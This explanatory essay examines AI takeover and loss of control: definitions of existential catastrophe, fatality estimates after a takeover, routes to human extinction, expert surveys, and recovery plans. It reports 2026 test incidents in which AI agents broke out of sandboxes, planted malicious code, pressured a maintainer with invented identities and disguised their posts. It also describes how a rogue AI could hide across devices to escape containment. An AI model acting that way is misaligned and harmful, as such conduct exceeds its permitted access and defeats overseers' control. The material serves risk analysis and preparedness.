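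The quiet takeover, with billions of people comfortable but powerless, seems to fall between bounded and strict loss of control. It would score very high on persistence as Stix and colleagues define it, because nobody could prevent the AI systems from acting against people's wishes. It isn't bounded, because people cannot contain it. But it isn't clearly strict either, because strict loss of control must be maximally severe as well as permanent.

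Permanent loss of control is arguably maximally severe in itself. Stix and colleagues come close to this view when they place the boundary of strict loss of control at the point where humanity "loses control over its future in an absolute sense". Read literally, this would include people living under permanent AI rule. But all of their strict scenarios end in extinction, and they explain in a footnote that they left out human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature". A government that planned with this scheme could prepare for blackouts, pandemics and extinction and still overlook a lasting takeover in which the economy kept growing.

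Stix and colleagues suggest that later researchers could measure severity by people's health or wellbeing instead of economic damage. Such a measure would distinguish a cruel AI regime from a comfortable one, but the quiet takeover might still score as mild. A severity scale would include what people lose in a comfortable takeover only if it counted loss of control as a harm in itself. Barrett and colleagues found that view in the literature, but researchers more often treat loss of control as a dangerous condition that may lead to harm.

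## The view that failure is final when humanity's long-run prospects are lost

A comfortable AI takeover causes little loss of life or output, but it may vastly reduce how good a future people can still reach. The philosopher Nick Bostrom judged catastrophes by their effect on that future long before the present debate about AI. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people could endure them. People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope with it, while a terminal one either kills them or permanently leaves them far less able to live the sort of life they aspire to.

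Bostrom's examples of "terminal" harm to a single person include permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison as well as death. For a whole people, they include permanent enslavement and genocide. A Nazi-style Reich that ruled for only a decade would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. By this standard, the quiet takeover resembles a life sentence for everyone and would not be endurable even with good food and medical care.

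Bostrom called a risk existential if it is both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and severely limit what it could become. He concluded that people cannot manage such risks by trial and error, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". This early form of the single-shot premise came twenty years before Yudkowsky's essay. Bostrom applied it to every outcome his definition covers, including those with survivors.

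His wording is a little too strong for cases where people survive. Bostrom feared that a civilisation that collapsed after using up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals might never recover. Its survivors could know exactly which mistake caused the collapse and still be unable to act on that knowledge. Trial and error requires both someone to notice the error and the means to try again, and an unrecoverable collapse, unlike extinction, removes only the means.

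The remark also follows from the definition, since nobody can undo a permanent loss. It therefore holds for every existential catastrophe but gives no reason to think that an AI failure would be one. Bostrom did think a badly programmed superintelligence could cause one, and he listed two ways this could happen. In one, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the other, it takes over and carries out its faulty goals, and the harm is that only a small part of what was possible and desirable ever comes about.

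### Parfit's comparison

The case for measuring catastrophes this way owes much to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most readers to disagree.

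His reason was the length of the future. He expected the Earth to remain habitable for at least another billion years, whereas civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that billion years were a day, ten thousand years would take up less than a second. A war that killed 99 percent of today's population would leave about eighty million people, whose descendants might live for the rest of the billion years.

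This assumes that the survivors can recover. If they could never rebuild, the 99 percent war would destroy almost as much of the future as extinction, and most of the difference Parfit saw between the two wars would disappear. On his argument, the last one percent matter so much mainly because of the people who may come after them. The same reasoning applies to the two imagined AI failures. The survived disaster kills a third of humanity but leaves the long future open, so it is closer to peace than one would expect from its death toll. The quiet takeover may kill hardly anyone, but it could still be closer to the war that kills everyone if the future under AI rule is permanently poor.

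### Bostrom's four classes

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom revised his definition to cover "premature" extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of the potential for "desirable" development. He also sorted existential catastrophes into four classes, according to whether and how humanity reaches technological maturity. By technological maturity he meant productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. The table shows which combination of survival, control and prospects each class falls under.

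| Class | What happens | People alive | People in control | Good prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | No | No | No |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Yes | Yes or no | No |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Yes or no | Yes or no | No |
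| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then permanently ruins them | Yes or no | Yes or no | No |

Only the last column is the same in every row. Survivors who destroy the AI but can only ever rebuild a poor society are in permanent stagnation, and so is the surveillance state in Tegmark's "1984", although people govern both. "Zookeeper" is more likely a flawed realisation, because the AI that keeps the humans would be technologically mature.

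"Conquerors", in which AI gets rid of humanity, is harder to classify. By "humanity", Bostrom meant Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include machines. If the AI systems went on to build an advanced civilisation with nothing of value in it, the outcome would be a flawed realisation, even though every human was dead. An event that Yudkowsky would describe as everyone dying could therefore belong to either of two classes, depending on what the AI did next.

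Subsequent ruination also complicates the idea of a single try. A society could pass its first critical try, build aligned superintelligence, enjoy good prospects for centuries and then lose them permanently. On Bostrom's view, success at the first critical try is necessary, but it does not guarantee that good prospects will last.

### Ord and the locked-in future

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition of an existential catastrophe to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He writes that existential risks "allow no second chances" and so call for foresight rather than trial and error, and for institutions that ensure humanity never suffers such a catastrophe. He describes the loss of potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a dystopia in which civilisation is intact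 but has little or no value.

An existential catastrophe need not look like a disaster. Convergence Analysis, a research group that compared the definitions, quotes Ord's view that an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress would count if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has achieved so far. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child may not suffer at the time, but the choice may determine much of their later life. By this standard, Tegmark's "Reversion", a return to a life like that of the Amish, could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone had voted for it.

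Ord also dates a catastrophe from the point of no return, which may come long before the worst effects. He applies this to climate change, where people alive now might make a disaster after this century almost inevitable. An AI takeover could likewise become a catastrophe on the day people lost their last realistic way of changing course, even if living standards rose for decades afterwards.

One part of Ord's account is in tension with "no second chances". He counts cases where very little potential is left as existential catastrophes, including cases with "some remote chance of recovery", and he deliberately leaves the threshold vague. A society with a one in a thousand chance of escape would have suffered an existential catastrophe but still have a second chance, though a very poor one.

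### When some chance of escape remains

Ord had examined this problem earlier with Owen Cotton-Barratt in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015). They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. If this is not an existential catastrophe, the term excludes the kind of event people should try hardest to prevent. But if it is one and humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent. They trace the difficulty to the assumption that potential is either intact or gone. They propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability.

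Suppose a good future is worth 100, permanent life under the regime is worth 0, and humanity starts with an 80 percent chance of the good future. The expected value is 80. If the takeover cuts that chance to 5 percent, expected value falls to 5, a loss of about 94 percent. If the remaining chance later disappears, expected value falls to 0, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count two existential catastrophes. If people instead escape and expected value returns to 80, the two philosophers would call the escape an existential eucatastrophe, an event that greatly increases expected value.

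On this definition people can recover from an existential catastrophe, which Bostrom's definition rules out. Someone who says that an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe may therefore mean either that humanity could never recover or that its chances had become very poor. Only the first meaning supports the claim that there can be no further attempt.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves compares the available definitions and considers whether "potential" could mean the value of the best future still possible. She rejects this because a dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of being overthrown would leave the best possible future unchanged. Strictly speaking, even extinction might, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom. She also rejects defining potential as how well things would go if humanity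 followed the best possible course, since many locked-in dictatorships are disasters precisely because nobody expects humanity to follow that course. She concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value.

Her versions of the definition use immediate, painless extinction as the yardstick. With V for the value of the future, C for the event in question and X for such an extinction, C is an existential catastrophe if

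E[V] − E[V if C] > α (E[V] − E[V if X]),

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90 percent would be reasonable, and so would 50 percent. In the example above, if extinction is worth 0, a takeover that left a 30 percent chance of escape would cost 50 of the original 80 points, or about 63 percent. That is an existential catastrophe at the lower threshold but not at the higher one.

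Greaves also explains why permanence is hard to judge as events happen. Shortly after a worldwide AI-assisted dictatorship took over, observers might be nearly certain that it would last, but they could not rule out its early collapse. If only the actual loss of value counts as an existential catastrophe, they could not know whether they were living through one. Conversely, in a case she calls "Secret lock-in", AI technology has made a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows. A resistance movement forms, and people might reasonably go on expecting it to win for as long as humanity exists.

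Suppose the resistance in that case discovers that the dictatorship is locked in. Their estimate of expected value would fall sharply that day, although the takeover did the damage long before. Greaves therefore prefers to ask what an event would cause rather than what it would indicate. By that test, the takeover is the catastrophe and the discovery is only bad news, because learning of the lock-in would not make the dictatorship any more permanent. Philosophers call this way of adjusting probabilities counterfactual imaging, in contrast to conditioning on new evidence.

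Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, objects that requiring permanence makes the definition too strict, because it excludes a civilisation that is crippled for a billion years and then recovers. Apollo Research nonetheless uses existential catastrophe as the boundary between its strict and bounded degrees of loss of control, reasoning that the concept separates permanent disasters from ultimately reversible ones. The boundary is clear in theory, but officials who had just been shut out by an AI system could not tell whether the disaster was permanent.

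### From catastrophe to permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki express permanence in explicit probabilities, based on three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. They count disempowerment as existential only if the loss of influence is extensive and lasting enough to curtail humanity's future potential, and they accept that deciding this involves value judgements.

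They write *p* for the probability of a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe and *Q* for the chance of avoiding all three endpoints once it has happened. The risk of an existential outcome by way of catastrophe is then

p(1 − Q).

If, to use invented figures, the chance of catastrophe were 10 percent and the chance of avoiding every endpoint afterwards were 70 percent, the risk of reaching an endpoint through catastrophe would be 3 percent. A second term covers endpoints that people reach without any such catastrophe, for example by gradually handing decisions to AI systems until they cannot take them back. If that added 2 percentage points, the total risk would be 5 percent, and an analyst who looked only at catastrophes would miss two-fifths of it.

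*Q* can't be calculated by multiplying the separate chances of avoiding each endpoint, because extinction also ends civilisation and human influence. If ten of 100 catastrophes ended in extinction, ten only in collapse and ten only in disempowerment, *Q* would be 70 percent. Multiplying the separate chances would give about 58 percent, because it counts the ten extinctions three times.

*Q* can also mislead governments when they use it to judge a policy. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, of which 7 percentage points are recoverable and 3 are not. A new safeguard prevents 5 of the recoverable points and 1 of the others. Existential risk falls from 3 to 2 percent, even though the chance of recovery after a catastrophe also falls, from 70 to 50 percent. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend comparing the whole product and not *Q* alone.

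Someone who holds the single-shot premise because of lost prospects is claiming that *Q* is close to zero for failures with sufficiently powerful AI. Stated this way, the premise needs evidence about what would stop survivors from rebuilding or regaining influence, because it no longer follows from a definition. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate *Q*.

### Whose idea of a good future?

Even if *Q* were low, people could still disagree about what had been lost. Bostrom acknowledged in 2002 that nobody can tell whether a future realises only a very narrow part of what is desirable without knowing what is desirable. For example, if a good future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, unless medicine or the freezing of bodies kept today's people from dying first.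 He did not try to settle whether a good future must include them.

Torres points out that a transhumanist, who wants technology to transform human beings, might measure potential by growth and intelligence, while an anarcho-primitivist might think humanity would fulfil its potential by returning to hunting and gathering. No further fact would settle their disagreement. Torres suggests defining the loss by reference to the present population and any future population "that we care about". This definition makes it explicit that the loss depends on values, but it does not specify who "we" are.

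MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, argue against the assumption that most futures are either near-best or near-worthless. If they are right, an AI failure could lock in values or institutions that deprive humanity of a third of what it might have achieved. Such a failure would be final, because people could never undo the loss, but the loss would be too small to count as an existential catastrophe on the usual definitions.

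Extinction itself raises the same problem. The 2013 definition lists premature extinction separately, and the word "desirable" applies only to the other kind of loss, so extinction counts as existential even if a theory of value implies that it is benign. In 2002, Bostrom had written the opposite, that if it really were better not to exist, collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. Greaves describes several views on which extinction might not be very bad. Some people give far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, some doubt that it is a loss if possible people never come to exist, and some think humans do more harm to animals than good to themselves. These people may still dread a permanent dictatorship enforced by technology. For them, an AI failure that left billions of people alive in misery could be worse than one that left nobody, and they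 would have to replace Greaves's yardstick of painless extinction.

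## Whether people would survive an AI takeover

Whether anyone would survive an AI takeover is a more factual question than what makes a future good. But no takeover has ever happened, so the available estimates are personal judgements. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives detailed estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). If a takeover happened, he thinks there would be about a 25 percent chance of literal human extinction, and he expects about 50 percent of living people would die. The second figure is an average over many possible outcomes, not a prediction that half of humanity would live.

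Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He also doubts that the answer matters much in practice, because a takeover would disempower people whether or not it killed them. But it matters a great deal to the argument that failure is final because everyone dies. If a takeover had a 25 percent chance of killing everyone, three takeovers in four would leave survivors, and whether there could be another attempt would depend on whether they could regain control.

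### Three causes of death

The largest part of the estimate concerns industrial expansion. Greenblatt thinks that if AI systems held all the power and had no reason to spare people, they would kill everyone as a by-product of growth, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for materials. But sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Some distant galaxies would recede out of reach during the delay, but he estimates that this loss would be well under a billionth of the resources that AI would eventually control. Keeping people only as uploads (digital copies of their minds) might reduce those resources by about a trillionth.

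A very weak motive could therefore be enough to save people, though perhaps only in shelters on a ruined planet. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that AI systems would have such a motive. They might care slightly about people because of their training, or someone else might reward them for keeping people alive. The reward could come from aliens they met later, or from a partner in acausal trade, a speculative kind of bargain between agents who cannot communicate but can predict what each would do for the other.

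He also sees about a 20 percent chance that a weak motive would not be enough. The AI systems might be too impatient to accept even a short delay, or be caught in an industrial race too intense for any of them to slow down. They might also never act on such a minor priority. The chance that a weak motive exists and suffices is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or roughly 70 percent.

Greenblatt adjusts this upwards a little. He thinks there is perhaps a 30 percent chance that AI would care much more about people, enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources on them, and that some AI systems might not want to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

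People could also die in the takeover itself. AI systems might kill them to improve their own chances of winning or of holding on to power, and failed attempts by other AI systems might kill many more. A weak motive to spare people would do little to prevent this, because killing them could bring a large advantage. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill most of humanity or almost nobody. He expects weaker AI to be deadlier, since it would find it harder to win without killing.

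The remaining cause is that an AI might actively want to kill people, or do something to them that amounts to killing. People appear often in training data, so an AI might develop strange preferences about them. It might also harm them to carry out a threat against someone else. Greenblatt considers both unlikely.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
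| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the 4% |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

The extinction figures come to about 23 percent, because the 5 percent applies only to the 85 percent of cases in which expansion has not already killed everyone. Greenblatt puts the total at about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die. That adds about 26 percentage points and brings average deaths to about half of humanity.

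He does not show how he reached the 35 percent, but it can be roughly reproduced from his other figures. If extinction is left out, those figures imply that, on average, about 16 percent of people would die from expansion, 21 percent from the takeover and perhaps 3 percent from a wish to kill. If these are independent, the combined toll is 1 − (0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97), or about 36 percent. They are probably not independent, since an AI that cared a lot about people would be less likely to kill them for any of these reasons.

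Greenblatt's definition of death is unusually broad. If an AI rewired everyone's brain to make them approve of it, he would count them all as dead, although their bodies lived on. He also counts people as dead if an AI uploads them, unless they consent or would accept it on reflection. Extinction means that the takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years.

Greenblatt's definition of extinction differs from the strict biological one that Sienicki and Sienicki use. If everyone agreed to be uploaded and no living bodies remained, humanity would be extinct by their definition but not by Greenblatt's. A world full of people with rewired brains would count as extinction only by Greenblatt's.

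### Would AI care even slightly?

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, makes the opposing case in *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023). He considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people, which could burn the biosphere for energy and harvest the Sun as well. If it enclosed the Sun, the Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to get rid of people, because they had just built one superintelligence and might build a rival. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than reliably monitoring them all.

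Greenblatt agrees with Soares that complete indifference would be fatal, but they disagree about how likely such indifference is. Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

*But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares people to horses after the invention of the car. The number of horses fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910. Those that remained were still useful or had owners who loved them. According to the supplement, people could not stay useful to a superintelligence, so they would survive only if it cared about them. An 80 percent fall in the human population would leave about 1.6 billion people. The comparison therefore illustrates mass death better than extinction,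 though horses would presumably have fared worse if people could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper and more fun to ride.

Paul Christiano replied under Soares's post that the chance of a takeover killing billions was more like 50 percent than 99 percent. Like Greenblatt, he thought sparing people would take only between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he pointed out that people would spend far more than that on many goals, including treating fictional characters well. He expected AI systems to form their preferences in a similarly messy way, and thought Soares was far too confident that they would not care about people at all.

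Christiano considered conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Even if a delay of a few days made almost no difference to AI systems as a whole, it could cause one of them to lose a war. The estimates of a billionth or less therefore apply only if the AI systems are at peace or can agree to share the losses from delay.

Soares answered that he expected one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly enough to keep such conflicts short. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he would not count as sparing anyone. He accepted that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, and said he was not arguing with high confidence against some small future for humanity, such as life in an alien zoo. He had not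 thought much about the details, because humanity would lose the rest of the universe either way.

Another participant objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, and compared the claim to a climate activist saying that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied that he was being misleading, saying that the futures he found plausible all involved something he would plainly call death. The same participant also doubted that an AI would need to kill people to stop them from building a rival, since it could assign several superintelligent police officers to every human.

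Greenblatt's notes drew similar objections, many of them to the 85 percent. One commenter under the notes put the chance of AI caring even a little at 10–15 percent at most. The commenter argued that developers who managed to instil real concern for people would have solved so much of alignment that there would probably be no takeover. Rescue by aliens would require them to care about existing humans in particular, and not to be satisfied with a trillion happy beings somewhere else.

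Changing this number from 85 percent to 12.5 percent, with the rest of the calculation unchanged, lowers the chance that a weak motive exists and suffices from about 70 percent to 10 percent. Industrial expansion would then probably kill most people. Greenblatt guessed in the discussion that about 60 percent of his case for slight caring came from trade and 40 percent from AI systems' own kindness, so his estimate depends heavily on trade with beings that nobody has ever observed.

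A different objection was that an AI could care slightly about people without devoting even a small share of its resources to them. Suppose that preserving the Earth required an AI to give up one galaxy. That may be only a billionth of what it could reach, but it is still about a hundred billion stars. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer people to no people and still choose the galaxy every time.

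Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up around a billionth of one's resources. This is stronger than a preference so faint that gaining any galaxy would outweigh it. He conceded that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not spare anyone. But he doubted that even fairly utilitarian people would kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, and he thought AI could plausibly have a similar respect for those who already exist. The critic thought this kind of caring made sense for humans but was a poor fit for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. The evidence from humans doesn't settle whether AI systems would care in this way, because they acquire their motives differently.

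Another critic expects a takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. The critic argues that if the oceans began to heat up, people would resist desperately, and the AI would either lose or wipe them out. The critic compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. On average, the critic expects a takeover to kill about 89 percent of people. But the critic groups extinction with a future in which a tiny fraction of humanity lives on in a sort of zoo, so the forecast does not give the probability that anyone would survive.

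### How hard it would be to kill everyone

These arguments mostly assume that AI systems could kill everyone if they chose to. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND Corporation, describes examining that assumption with an engineer and a mathematician. The team began with the hypothesis that no scenario could show conclusively that AI could wipe out humans, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then looked for ways AI might do so using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change.

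An AI probably could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Disease is more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But Vermeer's team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost 100 percent lethal. To cause extinction, the AI would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.

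Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But some greenhouse gases are much more powerful than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. So the team found two physically possible routes to extinction, though Vermeer stresses that both would be immensely difficult and that neither could happen by accident.

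According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and the ability to keep going without human support. These requirements are demanding while people still run the world, but after a complete takeover an AI would already control the physical systems and have little left to hide. The claim that extinction could not happen by accident also applies only to the methods Vermeer's team studied. In Greenblatt's main scenario, AI systems make the planet uninhabitable while building things, without aiming to kill people.

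The Existential Risk Observatory made a similar point about timing in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), arguing that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, which had 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 percent of the country's population. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

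The Rotterdam example also gives some support to the view that a takeover would kill few people, because it suggests that an AI could win without mass killing. Greenblatt likewise noted that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Commenters answered that coup leaders want people to rule over, whereas an AI might have no use for people. The physical difficulty of killing everyone therefore protects people mainly until they lose control, and after that their survival depends much more on the AI systems' goals.

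### What surveys ask

Expert surveys could provide a broader range of opinion, but the best-known one did not cover survival separately. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the relevant answers under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", but the researchers gave probabilities for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answers were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the version of the question. The quiet takeover would count as such disempowerment, so a researcher who answered 5 percent might have had in mind outcomes in which everyone dies or ones in which hardly anyone does.

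*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint of the same study, shows three versions of the question: one about future AI advances in general, one about people's inability to control AI, and one about the next 100 years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group assigned the versions at random, partly to find out whether the wording affected the answers. This is a sensible check, but every version combined extinction with disempowerment, so it cannot show which outcome respondents had in mind.

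Disempowerment is easily overlooked when others describe the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the question, but its own summary mentioned disempowerment only in brackets, after extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly modified version of the question to the audience of an event at Harvard. Their average answer before the event was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the AI researchers. One would expect more concern from people who had chosen to attend, but the answers do not show whether they worried more about dying or about losing power.

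Grace and colleagues also cite 2022 forecasts of extinction alone by 2100. The median forecast was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. These numbers are lower than those from the combined question, but the gap does not measure the risk of disempowerment, because the groups, dates and time limits also differed.

*Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll from December 2025, asked readers of a forum separately about mass loss of life and disempowerment, given artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median estimate was 15 percent for mass loss of life and 15 percent for disempowerment without it. About 80 percent of respondents did not regard disempowerment as "doom", so if asked only for their probability of doom, most would have given a probability of death. But only 21 people answered the question about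 definitions, 12 gave a probability of mass death, and the later questions drew five to seven responses each. The poll is better evidence of differences in how people use the word "doom" than of the likelihood of either outcome.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a larger survey from May and June 2026, asked only about deaths. Experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of people die within five years. The median estimate for the period to 2100 was 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. A disaster that killed a third of humanity and left the rest alive would count towards these figures, but a bloodless takeover would not. The forecasts also don't distinguish a catastrophe that kills 11 percent of people from one that kills everyone.

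## Whether survivors could regain control

Whether survivors of an AI failure could regain control would depend largely on how much control people had already lost when they tried. In a limited loss of control, an AI system has escaped supervision, but people still run the governments, the power stations and nearly all the computers. In a contested period, AI systems hold enough resources that nobody can just switch them off, but people still have enough to fight back. In a completed takeover, AI systems have effectively all the power. The boundaries between these stages are blurred, and people could cross one without noticing.

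### While people still hold most of the power

Limited losses of control are common in ordinary life, and people often recover from them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* gives the example of a lorry driver who skids on a wet road, slows down and still arrives safely. If the lorry crashes instead, the delivery company can send another, so the company keeps control of its deliveries even though the driver lost control of the lorry. But an earthquake that stopped most of its drivers at once might leave the company with no replacements. Similarly, the Titanic sank because the iceberg ruptured five compartments, one more than the ship could survive.

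In each case, recovery depends on reserves that the failure has not reached. After an AI failure, these might include officials who can still give orders, computers that still follow them, and staff who can do the work by hand. A shared fault could remove several at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an estimate that three companies supplied 88 percent of the business market for access to large language models in late 2025. Organisations that expect to cover for one another in an emergency may therefore all depend on the same model.

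In 2026, AI developers and testers had to correct several real failures of this limited kind. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then checked 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. Claude had been told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the roughly one hour before the library's security software removed it. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began the review, and has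 since tightened its monitoring.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered a similar failure in the same month. It had deliberately given the AI agents in one test internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) reported that the incident had caused no real-world harm and that the institute had since worked extensively on security and monitoring.

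People could correct these failures because the testers had both the ability and the authority to turn off the machines the models ran on. In the four incidents it eventually found, Anthropic saw no sign that a model had coordinated with others, hidden its actions or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. The British case was more worrying, because one agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless after someone challenged it, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. But no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about recovery from a takeover, in which AI systems would try to keep people from stopping them.

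These incidents are better evidence of how long a failure can go unnoticed. Anthropic's fourth incident dated from January, but the company found it only in August because its first search had missed the relevant records. The other incidents affected three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. AISI's hour is counted from the alert, and by then the unsanctioned activity had been going on for up to three days. AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An AI system trying to stay beyond human control could use such delays to copy itself or to acquire money and computers.

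Questioning the system might not help much either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the British test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that local incidents and exercises can help analysts assess particular means of recovery. But applying the results to a whole civilisation requires assumptions about which resources would survive, which systems depend on one another, and whether anyone could restore them. Stopping a test run provides almost no evidence about any of these.

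### When AI systems can fight back

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a plan for the contested period. It treats separately the two cases in the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control. If regaining control is extremely costly, governments need a plan for responding. If it is impossible, no response would work, so the only useful measures are those taken beforehand to keep recovery possible, even if costly.

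Governments respond in two steps. They first contain the AI systems by cutting off what the systems need to operate, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. They then have to neutralise the threat before reconnecting anything, because otherwise the AI systems would regain what they need to operate. For example, a rogue AI might hide pieces of itself on thousands of household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. Once the authorities appeared to be relaxing their restrictions, the program would reassemble the AI, which would then know why its first attempt had failed. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could be nearly certain of having removed such a threat if they replaced the networks and computers altogether, but doubts that they would do so unless the damage was already close to existential.

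People have the best chance of regaining control early, when an AI system has just escaped and still depends on computers they can identify. Once it has spread, they need cruder measures. The most extreme ones in the plan shut down power and production, which would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. In Apollo Research's scheme, this could still count as a bounded loss of control, because people would have contained it. But a government might well delay the order until it was too late. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing food supplies and backup power in advance, partly to make leaders more willing to act. An AI system that expected leaders to act might also be less likely to attempt a takeover.

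AI systems that still obey people could help, but using them is also risky. Gruetzemacher discusses a proposal by RAND's Michael Vermeer for a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down and destroy a rogue one. To work, it would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. People would then be removing the constraints on a second AI when they had good reason to doubt they could control either one.

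Even with the right tools, governments might not know who was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought an effective response to an AI might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so widely. The designers had written that spread into the scenario, so the exercise does not show that a real AI could achieve it, but it does suggest that people could lose valuable time deciding what had happened.

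In an earlier RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments had no common framework for analysing loss of control incidents and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem. They recommend a shared definition, agreed criteria for detection and regular exercises.

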